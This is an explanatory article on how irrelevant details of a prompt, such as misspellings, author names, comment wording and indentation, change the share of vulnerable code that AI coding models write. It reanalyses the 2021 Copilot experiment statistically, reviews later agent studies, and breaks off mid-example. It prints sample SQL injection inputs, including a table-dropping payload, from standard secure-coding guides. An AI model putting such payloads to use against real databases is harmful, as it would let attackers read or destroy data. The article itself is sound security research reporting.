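# How superficial features of a prompt affect the security of AI-generated code

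## Vulnerable code, vulnerability rates and superficial prompt changes

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that generate text, and programmers use them heavily to write software. A programmer gives the model a request, called the prompt, and gets a program back. The program may do its job and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Details of the prompt that have no bearing on the task can affect whether the program is vulnerable, such as a typing error, the wording of a comment, an author's name at the top of the file, or the use of tabs instead of spaces. Researchers have studied this sensitivity since *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad et al., 2021), which varied the prompts given to GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Measuring the sensitivity requires clear definitions of a vulnerability and of a superficial detail, and the latter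 is harder to define.

### How a model writes a program

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again until the program is complete. Models learn to do this in pretraining, when developers train them to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents, much of it source code. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

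A prompt for code can be an ordinary sentence ("write a function that looks up a student") or the beginning of a source file that the model continues, with a function's name and a comment describing what the function should do. Many security experiments use the second kind, so their prompts contain variable names, comments and indentation that a researcher can alter without changing the task.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, those probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more probable token. Its output is then repeatable in principle, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce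 different outputs across calls.

### SQL injection in two queries

The choice of a single token can settle whether a program is secure. SQL is the language in which programs send queries to databases. Suppose a school's website has to look up a student by the name that a visitor typed into a form, and the program holds that name in a variable called `name`. One way to write the query in Python is to join strings together:

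```python
query = "SELECT * FROM Students WHERE student = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Another is to leave a placeholder and hand over the name separately, as a parameter:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM Students WHERE student = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

For a visitor who types `Alice`, both versions fetch the same record. Now an attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a`. The first version pastes this into the query, and the database receives:

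```sql
SELECT * FROM Students WHERE student = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark in the input ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as a command. Because `'a'='a'` is always true, the condition holds for every row and the attacker gets the whole table. In the second version, the database searches for a student whose name is exactly `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

This is SQL injection, and a tester who tries only `Alice` will not notice it. The attack above adapts one in MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard description of the flaw, which recommends parameterised queries. The school table comes from OpenSSF's *pyscg-0010*, a page in a secure-coding guide by an open-source security group. That page also gives a more destructive input, `Robert'); DROP TABLE students;--`, which deletes the table if the program uses a database function that runs several commands at once.

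The two queries are identical up to `student = `. The model then writes either a quotation mark or a question mark, and that choice largely determines the rest of the query. If the two options have similar probabilities, a small change to the prompt can change which one the model writes.

### CWE numbers

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that gives each type of software flaw a number. SQL injection is CWE-89. Path traversal, where an attacker puts characters such as `../` in a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder, is CWE-22. The catalogue is a tree that runs from abstract "pillars" down to specific "variants", so its categories nest and overlap. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a few lines of C that ask the user for the length of a shopping list and reserve memory for it without checking the answer. This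 code falls under CWE-20 (improper input validation), two more specific entries about unchecked quantities, and CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption). If the answer is negative, CWE-190 (integer overflow) also applies.

Because of this overlap, researchers commonly write each task around one CWE and check only for that one, so "secure" in most of the experiments means free of one particular flaw. For example, a login function that resists SQL injection but stores passwords badly passes a test for CWE-89.

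### Three kinds of security check

Human experts can judge whether a generated program is vulnerable, and Pearce and colleagues read programs by hand when their software could not assess them. But reading thousands of programs takes too long, so most studies use one of three automatic checks.

A static analyser looks for flaws in source code without running it. CodeQL, from GitHub, and Bandit, a tool for Python, both do this by matching the code against rules. This is fast and works even on code that can't run as it stands, but a rule covers only the forms its author thought of. Bandit flags a string-built SQL query as CWE-89 when the whole query is in one assignment, but OpenSSF notes that it misses the same query built over two lines. Static analysers also raise false alarms. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) describes a CodeQL rule for checking web addresses that misses insecure code differing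 slightly from the expected pattern and also flags a secure implementation as a flaw.

In an experiment on prompts, an edit might do no more than lead the model to build its query on two lines instead of one. The program would be just as vulnerable, but Bandit would no longer flag it, so the edit would appear to have improved security.

An executable test runs the program on an attack and checks only the outcome, so coding style doesn't affect the result. For SQL injection, the test can check whether the data survived. For other flaws, it can check whether the program finishes within a time limit or reads memory outside its bounds. But somebody has to write an attack for every task, and the program has to be complete enough to run. A pass shows only that the program withstood the attacks in the test.

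The third option is a model judge, a language model that reads the code and grades it. *GoodVibe* (2026), a paper on training models to write safer code, relies on such a judge and describes it as a consistent measuring instrument rather than an absolute oracle. That seems about right, though the judge's consistency may itself be a problem here. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which audits model judges in software engineering, reports that earlier work found their decisions vary with the choice of model, task format and prompt design. A judge could in principle react to the same comments and variable names whose effect on the code-writing model a researcher is trying to measure.

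*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses two kinds of check. It reports a "Safe Code Rate", the share of programs that a trained judge classifies as safe, and security scores from tests that run the code. These results may not agree because they measure different things.

### From verdicts to rates

The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that a given check marks as vulnerable. Each rate is specific to the tasks, prompts, model settings and check used.

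A program that does nothing also counts as secure, because it contains no query into which an attacker could inject anything. Milder cases occur in real experiments. Pearce and colleagues count a program as non-vulnerable if it assembles an SQL query unsafely but stops before sending it to the database. They chose this rule to avoid overstating the problem, and they did not check whether programs did what the prompt asked.

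The secure-and-functional rate counts only programs that both do the task and pass the security check. If *b* of *n* programs do both, the rate is *b*/*n*. For example, a model might write 100 programs, of which 80 do the task and 50 of those 80 are secure. If 5 of the 20 broken programs also contain the flaw, the vulnerability rate is 35% (30 working programs plus 5 broken ones), and the secure-and-functional rate is 50%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the other 15 programs are broken but don't contain the flaw.

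Now suppose an edit to the prompt causes 20 of the 30 working but vulnerable programs to come out broken and harmless instead. The vulnerability rate drops from 35% to 15%, but a programmer has gained nothing, because the secure-and-functional rate is still 50%.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses a Conditional Vulnerability Rate, which divides by the number of working programs only. In the example, this rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, before the edit. Peng and colleagues define func-sec@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs for a task is both functional and secure. They estimate it from *n* samples, *b* of which are both, as 1 − C(*n*−*b*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and average over tasks. With *k* = 1 this is *b*/*n*. With larger *k* it measures whether the model can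 produce a secure solution at all. For one task with 50 good programs in 100, the score is 50% at *k* = 1 and 99.9% at *k* = 10.

### What makes a change superficial

Informally, a superficial change is an edit to the prompt that shouldn't matter. More precisely, let A be the set of programs that do what the prompt asks, and let S be the set of programs in A that are also secure. An edit is superficial if it changes neither A nor S. This definition depends only on what the programmer wants and what an attacker could do, not on any model.

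"What the prompt asks" has to mean what a competent programmer would take it to ask, so that a misspelt word still counts as part of the request. If the edit renames a function, correct programs have to use the new name, so the two sets of correct programs are the same only after the original name is restored.

These are the usual types of superficial prompt change. Several of the examples come from Pearce and colleagues and from *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025), which tested whether such edits stop generated code from working but did not look at security.

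| Type of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Filter an input list | Filher an input list |
| Synonym | remove the given email | delete the given email |
| Word order | remove the given email from all subscriptions | using the given email, remove it from all subscriptions |
| Comment style | one block of documentation (a docstring) | the same text as single-line comments |
| Variable name | `numbers` | `VAR_0` |
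| Layout | indentation with spaces | indentation with tabs |
| Author line | none | `__author__` followed by a name |
| Organisation or place | for a chess club in Lisbon | for a football club in Oslo |

Rabbi and colleagues instead require the edited prompt's similarity to the original to score above some threshold. A computer can check this easily, but similarity is not the same as keeping the task unchanged. Changing "at least" to "at most" reverses the task with little change to the text, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the task. Automatic editing tools can also change the meaning. In Rabbi and colleagues' examples, a synonym tool turns `getPositive` into `catchPositive`, although "catch" in programming usually means handling an error, and another edit produces the phrase "input stimulation list".

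Some cases put more strain on the definition, and it's worth going through them because the experiments contain nearly all of them.

Pearce and colleagues added the words "in a secure manner" to the start of one prompt's comment. This change is not superficial. S stays the same, because the same programs are still both correct and secure, but A shrinks, because a vulnerable program could satisfy the original wording and cannot satisfy the new one. The definition needs both sets to exclude changes like this.

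Another version places the comment `#NOTE: fixed sql injection vulnerability` above the function. It is less clear whether this comment is superficial. It contains no request, but it names the flaw and implies that the code below is free of it, so any reader would take a vulnerable function there to be a mistake. It is therefore best classed with explicit security instructions. The shorter comment `#NOTE: fixed` is superficial because it does not indicate what was fixed.

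Typing errors usually don't change the meaning of a prompt, but some do. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) shows a prompt with a worked example in which the function should return `https://subdomain.example.com` for the inputs `example.com` and `subdomain`. A wrong letter in the surrounding description leaves the task intact, but a wrong letter in the returned address produces an example that no sensible program can satisfy, or one that defines a slightly different task. If the same letter changes in both the input and the output, the example stays consistent and the edit is superficial. An experiment that alters characters at random will include all these kinds of edits, so its average will mix the effects of superficial and substantive changes.

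Deleting a phrase can change A, S or neither. The same prompt requires the function to return the domain itself if the subdomain is empty or invalid. Without that phrase, a program that returns nothing for an invalid subdomain becomes acceptable, so A grows. The prompt also describes the subdomain as "user-input", which indicates that it may come from an attacker. Deleting that word leaves A unchanged but alters S, because a program that trusts the value may then be secure. Deleting a comment that only repeats what the function's name makes clear changes neither A nor S.

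Mentions of an organisation need a similar check, because they can change what the code is required to do. Changing a chess club to a football club leaves the requirements for a membership list the same, but changing it to a hospital may add legal duties about patient records.

The last case is the author line. Pearce and colleagues added the name of Andrey Petrov, lead author of the popular Python library urllib3. They reasoned that other people had probably vetted such popular code for security errors, so his name might be associated with better code. This edit is superficial by the definition, because every program that was correct and secure without the name is correct and secure with it. But the name still carries some information, which makes it misleading to call it "irrelevant".

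### Two senses of "irrelevant"

In the definition above, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to what the user needs. A feature of a prompt can be irrelevant in this sense and still help predict what text comes next. If careful authors and careful spelling tend to go with careful code, then the author's name and the spelling of the comments would help someone guess the next line of a file found on the internet, even though a programmer couldn't learn from them what the new function ought to do.

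Pearce and colleagues argue that because Copilot generates the most likely completion of a prompt, which is not necessarily the best one, "semantically irrelevant features" can strongly influence the quality of its code. For a user, a model that writes worse code after a misspelt comment has failed, but it may have done what pretraining rewarded, because misspelt comments may have appeared next to worse code in the training data. An edit is irrelevant to pretraining only if the text that follows has the same distribution with and without it. An extra blank line may come close to meeting this condition, but an author's name does not.

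Today's assistants have had a lot of training after pretraining that pushes them towards what users want, so we can't assume that they still behave as if they were just predicting the next line. Experiments are needed to find out how far they do.

### Flips and shifts

An experiment compares the edited prompt with a control prompt, which is the same prompt without the edit. The comparison can reveal a flip, which is a change in one program's verdict from secure to vulnerable or the reverse, or a shift, which is a change in the vulnerability rate over many programs. Either can occur without the other, so many flips don't prove a shift.

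In the earlier example, the model writes either a question mark (secure) or a quotation mark (vulnerable). If the control prompt gives the question mark a probability of 0.51 and a typing error lowers this to 0.49, the program at temperature zero changes from secure to vulnerable on practically every run. At temperature 1, the same edit raises the vulnerability rate from 49% to 51%, and detecting that shift would take thousands of programs per prompt. The effect is much larger at temperature zero because the model picks the more probable character, however small the difference in probability.

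Flips can also cancel out. If, of 100 programs, an edit makes 10 secure ones vulnerable and 10 vulnerable ones secure, there are 20 flips but no shift in the vulnerability rate. A developer who will use one particular program has reason to care about the flips, while someone deciding whether it's worth correcting spelling in prompts across a company should care about the shift.

Above temperature zero, a single flip between secure and vulnerable code is weak evidence that an edit to the prompt had an effect. Suppose a model writes a vulnerable program 40% of the time for some prompt. Two runs of the same unedited prompt will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. To account for this, when Sternfeld and colleagues raise the temperature to 0.8, they generate ten programs for every version of a prompt and test statistically whether the counts of vulnerable programs differ by more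 than chance would produce.

Running every prompt at temperature zero avoids most of this noise, but some models don't allow it. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. With models like these, a researcher has to run both the control prompt and the edited one many times and compare their vulnerability rates.

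## The 2021 Copilot experiment with 17 versions of one prompt

In August 2021, about two months after GitHub launched a preview of Copilot, Pearce and colleagues tested how small edits to a prompt changed the security of Copilot's suggestions. They wrote 17 versions of one prompt, asked Copilot for 25 programs per version, and counted the vulnerable ones. This was a side experiment in a paper best known for finding about 40% of Copilot's programs vulnerable.

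### The task

The prompt is a short Python file for a website that manages email subscriptions. It connects to a database through the MySQLdb library. A comment and a function header then describe a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions and returns the number removed, and Copilot has to write the body. Further down, the file passes the function an address from a visitor's web request, so an attacker can control the value.

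MySQLdb uses `%s` as its placeholder in parameterised queries, which means that a secure line and a vulnerable one can look almost the same:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subs WHERE email = %s", (email,))   # secure
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subs WHERE email = '%s'" % email)   # vulnerable
```

Only the second line pastes the address into the query.

Copilot showed its highest-scoring suggestion in the editor and listed the others in a separate window. The score was the average probability the model gave to the suggestion's tokens. Pearce and colleagues requested the suggestions by hand, discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile, and used CodeQL to check the rest for SQL injection. They chose this flaw because the internet has plenty of code both with and without it, and because they thought code was either clearly vulnerable to it or clearly secure.

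### The results

Across the 17 versions, Copilot produced 407 valid programs, of which 152 (37%) were vulnerable. Each version makes a single change to the control prompt, so the misspelt version, for example, has no author line. The *p*-values in the last column, which are not from the paper, give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference from the control at least as large as the one in that row. The labels follow the paper's text because its table uses D-5 twice.

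| Label | Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Rate | Top suggestion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CON | None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% | secure | |
| M-1 | Author line: Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% | secure | 0.73 |
| M-2 | Author line: Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% | secure | 0.14 |
| M-3 | Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% | secure | 0.54 |
| M-4 | Misspelt comments and names | 13 of 23 | 57% | secure | 0.04 |
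| D-1 | Comment reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% | vulnerable | 0.36 |
| D-2 | "delete" instead of "remove" in the comment | 9 of 25 | 36% | vulnerable | 0.54 |
| D-3 | `#NOTE: fixed` added | 9 of 25 | 36% | vulnerable | 0.54 |
| D-4 | `#NOTE: fixed sql injection vulnerability` added | 12 of 25 | 48% | secure | 0.14 |
| D-5 | "in a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 | 40% | secure | 0.36 |
| D-6 | Comment deleted | 13 of 25 | 52% | secure | 0.08 |
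| D-7 | Comment turned into a docstring | 6 of 25 | 24% | secure | 1 |
| C-1 | Database login details read from environment variables | 8 of 25 | 32% | secure | 0.75 |
| C-2 | Secure database function added | 0 of 18 | 0% | secure | 0.03 |
| C-3 | Vulnerable database function added | 17 of 18 | 94% | vulnerable | 0.000005 |
| C-4 | A PostgreSQL library instead of MySQLdb | 6 of 24 | 25% | secure | 1 |
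| C-5 | sqlite3 library instead of MySQLdb | 9 of 25 | 36% | secure | 0.54 |

Not all of these edits are superficial. D-4 and D-5 mention security, and changing the library changes the code a correct program must contain. Deleting the comment is superficial, because the comment only repeats the function's long name (`remove_email_from_all_subscriptions_ret_count`).

Copilot's top suggestion was secure for the control prompt but vulnerable for 4 of the 17 versions, or 23.5% (the paper prints 25.53%). Three of those versions changed the comment by rewording it, replacing "remove" with "delete", or adding `#NOTE: fixed`. The fourth added a vulnerable function.

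These flips matter to a programmer who accepts whatever appears first. But Pearce and colleagues report only one batch of suggestions per version, so we can't tell whether the control's top suggestion would have stayed secure in a second run. The flips also don't match the rates of vulnerable suggestions. The misspelt file and the file without a comment had the highest rates after the version with the added vulnerable function, yet the top suggestion for both was secure.

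### How much of this could be chance?

The misspelt prompt has the lowest *p*-value of any superficial edit, so it's worth working that one through. Together with the control it produced 48 programs, 19 of them vulnerable. If spelling made no difference, those 19 would be spread over the two groups at random, as if someone had shuffled 48 cards and dealt 25 into one pile and 23 into the other. The probability that exactly *k* vulnerable programs land in the control's pile is

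C(25, *k*) × C(23, 19 − *k*) / C(48, 19).

For the actual result, *k* = 6, this probability is 0.018. Fisher's exact test adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than this one, in either direction, which gives *p* = 0.038. For the two author lines, where 4 of 25 programs were vulnerable with Petrov and 11 of 24 with Pearce, the same test gives *p* = 0.032.

Both *p*-values are below 0.05, the usual threshold. But the table contains 16 comparisons with the control, and when an edit has no effect, its *p*-value can still fall below 0.05 up to one time in 20. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons. For the misspellings this gives about 0.6, which is not evidence of an effect.

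The comparison between the two author names is harder to correct. The 17 versions form 136 possible pairs, and Petrov's has the lowest count apart from the version with the secure function, so comparing it with a high count was likely to show a large difference. One could argue that nobody searched through the pairs, since the famous name against the obscure one is the obvious comparison. However, Pearce and colleagues' stated hypothesis was that Petrov's name would improve on the control, and that difference is 4 vulnerable programs against 6, with *p* = 0.73.

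Another approach is to ask whether all the versions could share a single vulnerability rate. The control and the 11 versions with changed metadata or comments (M-1 to D-7) produced 297 programs, 112 of them vulnerable, so the shared rate would be 37.7%. A chi-square test measures how far the counts stray from this. For each version, it takes the difference between the actual count *x* and the expected count *np*, squares it, and divides by the variance that chance would produce:

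χ² = Σ (*x* − *np*)² / (*np*(1 − *p*)),

where *n* is the number of programs for that version and *p* is now the shared rate. Petrov's version contributes 5.0, the misspellings 3.5, the deleted comment 2.2, and the control and the docstring 2.0 each. The other seven versions add only 2.0 between them. The total is 16.7. With 12 versions and one estimated rate there are 11 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would give a total at least this large about 12% of the time. Leaving out the two comments that mention security lowers this to about 8%. So the data lean slightly towards real differences, but they don't rule out that every one of these prompts had the same rate.

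If the true rate was about 38%, the control's 24% was low by chance. That low figure makes nearly every edit look harmful, because nine of the 11 other versions have more vulnerable programs than the control, one has the same number and only Petrov's has fewer. But chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the control and the other 11 combined (106 of 272, or 39%) about one time in five. The control is also a shortened version of another prompt in the same paper, and Copilot wrote 8 vulnerable programs out of 12 for the longer prompt.

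With only 25 programs per version, failing to find an effect is also weak evidence that there is none. If tabs really raise the rate from 24% to 36%, as in the table, a researcher would need around 225 programs for each of the two prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. With 25 programs each, the researcher would have that chance only if the edited prompt's rate were roughly 60% or more.

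The effect of the added vulnerable function remains significant after correction, with a *p*-value of 0.000005 that stays below 0.0001 when multiplied by 16. The evidence for the secure function is less convincing when compared with the control, because the control had few vulnerable programs to begin with, and the *p*-value of 0.03 is not significant after the correction. But 0 vulnerable programs out of 18 would be very unlikely at a rate of 38%, and the difference between the two added functions (0 of 18 against 17 of 18) has a *p*-value of about four in a billion.

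### Why the tests are only approximate

Fisher's test and the chi-square test both assume that the programs are independent. But Copilot returned its suggestions in batches, each from a single request. If the programs in a batch resemble one another, 25 of them carry less information than 25 independent ones.

With duplicates removed, a secure program that Copilot wrote ten times would count once, while ten slightly different vulnerable programs would count ten times. So "6 of 25" is the share of distinct programs that are vulnerable, and the probability that Copilot writes a vulnerable program could be higher or lower. Removing duplicates may also explain why the versions with an added function have only 18 programs each, since Copilot may have repeated itself more often when it had an example to copy.

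GitHub did not disclose Copilot's default temperature or which lines of a file the tool sent to the model. Pearce and colleagues therefore could not confirm that the model received every edit, though it probably did because the file was so short.

The most serious limitation is that the experiment covers one task and one weakness. More suggestions would give a more precise rate for this misspelt file, but would not show the effect of misspellings in general. The experiment also compares only one famous author's name with one obscure author's name, so any difference could come from fame or from something else about the two names. A proper test would need many tasks and several names of each kind.

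### What the researchers concluded and what others made of it

Pearce and colleagues wrote that Copilot did not diverge far from the control, with the notable exceptions of the two added functions, and that they might have too few samples to draw statistical conclusions. But they pointed out that edits with no semantic meaning could make the top suggestion vulnerable.

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" is looser in its comments on individual versions. It describes the reworded comment's 10 vulnerable programs out of 25 as "significantly more" than the control's 6, but calls the effect of the environment variables "negligible", although that version had 8 out of 25, only two fewer than the reworded comment.

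The slides for *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, a talk Pearce, Tan and colleagues gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022, show how they chose the names. Petrov had a very popular library and stood for well-vetted code, while Pearce had a handful of little-used open-source contributions and was "otherwise, a rando". The researchers had no idea whether tabs or spaces were more common in open-source code. The closing slide on this experiment again reports that Copilot "did not diverge much" from the baseline except when it had SQL examples.

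Popular accounts left out most of this caution. *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*, an article from the researchers' own university, NYU Tandon, says that Copilot's code "wasn't bad" with a famous programmer's name and had more flaws when the researchers used their own. It attributes the difference to the model having seen less of the researchers' code, which made its suggestions sloppier. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it used only one of the researchers' names. The security company GitGuardian wrote that the researchers had tricked Copilot into thinking a well-known developer was writing, and that it then produced less vulnerable code than with Pearce's name. The same post presents the choice between tabs and spaces as another factor in security, based on a difference of 9 vulnerable programs to 6.

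Pearce and colleagues made three guesses about cues to good code, and only one matched the results. They expected `#NOTE: fixed` to improve security because they assumed that such comments go with repaired functions, and they hoped that the environment variables would encourage good practice. Both versions did slightly worse than the control. The third guess, which is the one people retell, was right by a difference of two programs. That story is appealing and could be true.

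When Pearce and colleagues republished the paper in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, they kept the table and the statistical caveat but cut their comments on the author names.

### Secure and vulnerable code nearby

Strictly speaking, the added functions are also superficial edits, because they do not change whether a query is safe. But unlike a tab or a misspelt word, they give the model database code to copy, so they are a useful comparison for the weaker edits. Pearce and colleagues suggested that the strongest predictor of vulnerable SQL in a codebase is other vulnerable SQL already in it, and that Copilot reproduces this pattern.

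Current models still do this, though the effect is smaller than Copilot's jump from 0% to 94%. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can explore a project, edit its files and run commands. One experiment had 96 tasks, in which agents had to build a new web application in a project that already contained up to five others. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the prompt did not mention them. The researchers checked the results with functional tests and real attacks.

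Compared with an empty project, vulnerable neighbouring code lowered the rate of secure and functional solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents, and secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4. The average gap between the two was therefore 7.8 points, and the largest was 12.5 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to fill in missing code, while similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or vulnerable. The gap between the two conditions averaged 35.4 points across five agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol dropping from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the agents having to read the surrounding code to do the task.

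These numbers make the popular account of the author names look less plausible. The difference between Petrov (16%) and Pearce (46%) is 30 points. Taken at face value, that would mean one line with a name in it affected Copilot nearly as much as vulnerable code on the same problem affects agents in the C and C++ tasks. The comparison is rough because Copilot was a much weaker model.

Sun and colleagues also gave agents neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new application, and these changed its security only a little. This result fits better with agents copying specific patterns than with models mainly picking up a general impression of careless code, since in that case any insecure neighbour should have done harm. The agents' own explanations also support copying. When the researchers asked about vulnerable code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar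 code elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model's account of its own choices may be inaccurate.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, did not find this effect. It showed models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 functions, covering 75 types of flaw. Models reproduced the vulnerabilities no less often when they saw the repaired version. The survey concludes that the tendency to write vulnerable code is entrenched in what the models have learned. Another possible explanation is that a repair often changes only a line or two, so the two versions differ much less than two complete functions written in opposite styles.

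An added example also makes the prompt longer, and the extra length alone might do harm. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *A.S.E 2.0*. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects, and for 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same flaw. They first gave the model the code it needed to write a secure solution. Adding one vulnerable example then raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant code of the same length in the same place raised it by 0.6 points.

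Yu and colleagues also tried two changes that are closer to superficial edits. Projects often have a function that performs a security check, with a descriptive name such as `check_permission`. Giving this function a neutral name throughout the project lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by 3.1 points. Moving the security code to the middle of the supplied text lowered that share by 0.6 points when the text was 4,000 tokens long and by 5.9 points when it was 64,000. These are exploratory estimates from three models, but they are based on far more tasks than the Copilot experiment. They suggest that changing a name or position can shift the result by a few points even when the code does the same thing.

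## Typing errors and single-character edits

The Copilot experiment tested misspellings on a single task. In 2026, Sternfeld and colleagues ran a much larger test, editing the tokens of 108 programming prompts in 18 ways each and giving every version to three open models. A single wrong letter in a prompt sometimes led a model to write a vulnerable program instead of a secure one. It is harder to tell from their results how often this happens, or how much of it would come from errors that programmers actually make.

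### Two tests for each program

The prompts come from CWEval, Peng and colleagues' benchmark of 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each prompt contains a function header and a description, often with an example, and the model writes the function's body. Peng and colleagues never asked for secure code in the prompts and kept words such as "safe" out of variable names, to imitate a programmer who isn't thinking about security. But the prompts do include the facts that make a task risky, for example that a value comes from a user.

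Every task has a functional test and a security test, both run on the same program. Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions for each task, including one that passes both tests and one that passes only the functional test. These solutions show that a working program can contain the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality.

An edit to the prompt can lead the model to write a working but vulnerable program instead of a working, secure one, or to write a program that doesn't work at all. Both outcomes lower the secure-and-functional rate, Sternfeld and colleagues' main measure, but only the first creates a security problem that a programmer is likely to miss.

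### Eighteen edits per token

Sternfeld and colleagues replaced one character with a random letter, replaced three characters within a token, or replaced the whole token with one of the ten most similar tokens. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They made six edits of each kind per token. The prompts average 100 to 146 tokens, depending on the model and language, so a typical prompt has between 1,800 and 2,600 edited versions.

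The three main models were CodeLlama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DeepSeek-Coder with 33 billion and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. All three ran at temperature zero. The table gives their results on the unedited prompts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that both worked and were secure.

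| Language | CodeLlama 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

These results are weak by current standards. When Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on newer models in October 2026, 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, and about 66% both worked and were secure.

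### How many tasks the edits affected

In their headline figures, Sternfeld and colleagues count a weakness type as affected if at least 10 of roughly 2,000 edits changed the verdict. By that standard, a large share of weakness types was affected, and the three kinds of edit had similar effects. But if a task just meets the threshold, a programmer who makes one random error in the prompt has only about a 1 in 200 chance of changing the verdict.

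In Python, edits affected many weakness types, but only a small fraction of the edits had any effect on each one. With a threshold of one edit, Python was the most affected language, and with a threshold of 50 it was the least. In Go, edits affected few weakness types but had strong effects on those. I would give the Go result little weight, though, because CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder each passed only about three of the 19 Go tasks to begin with, so the average harm for each model depends on about three prompts.

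Some tasks were much more sensitive than the threshold of 10 suggests. For a later analysis of the models' internal activations, Sternfeld and colleagues needed cases in which at least 10% of edits changed the secure-and-functional verdict. They found such cases for 18 kinds of task, including SQL injection, command injection and weak encryption, each in at least one model and language.

Many of these changes involve broken programs. To isolate the effect on security, Sternfeld and colleagues also counted the edits that changed the security verdict but not the functional verdict. These were rarer, and few weakness types had 50 or more of them. Edits also changed functionality at more places in the prompt than they changed security. So a programmer's typing error is more likely to produce a program that fails its tests than a working one with a new vulnerability.

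### More harm than good?

Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that the edits do more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. They compare the average share of edits that made the model fail, among tasks it passed with the unedited prompt (*h*), with the average share that made it pass, among tasks it failed with the unedited prompt (*i*).

But *h* can be larger than *i* even if the edits make no difference to the overall rate. If the model passes a share *p* of the tasks with unedited prompts, the edits change its secure-and-functional rate by

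(1 − *p*) × *i* − *p* × *h*.

The gains and losses cancel when *h*/*i* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. CodeLlama passed 10% of the C tasks, so *h* would have to be nine times as large as *i*. In Python, where it passed 40%, *h* would have to be 1.5 times as large. The required ratio is higher when a model fails most tasks, because it has few successes to lose and many failures that an edit might fix.

The imbalance was greatest for the two models with the lowest starting rates, but this arithmetic would produce the same pattern without any real shift. The edits may still lower the overall rate, and it would be surprising if random damage to a prompt helped on average. But comparing *h* with *i* can't establish that the edits lower it.

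### Where the error falls

Edits did the least harm near the beginning of the prompt. Harm rose through the first third, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. The middle of a CWEval prompt is mostly description, so the pattern may be due to the content there rather than its position. Moving the same sentence to different places would test this, but this experiment kept the text in its original order.

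At most of the sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 edits changed the verdict, so the exact replacement mattered. This would make sense if the model was close to a tie between secure and vulnerable code. At a few positions, nearly all 18 edits changed the verdict. These positions tended to be in parts of the prompt that define the task, such as the values in a worked example. Edits there often change which programs are correct, so they aren't superficial.

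### Four edits up close

One prompt asks for a Python function that unpacks a tar archive into a folder, returning `True` if this succeeds and `False` otherwise. The risk is path traversal, because the file names inside an archive can contain `../`. With the unedited prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that checks every name first. In simplified form:

```python
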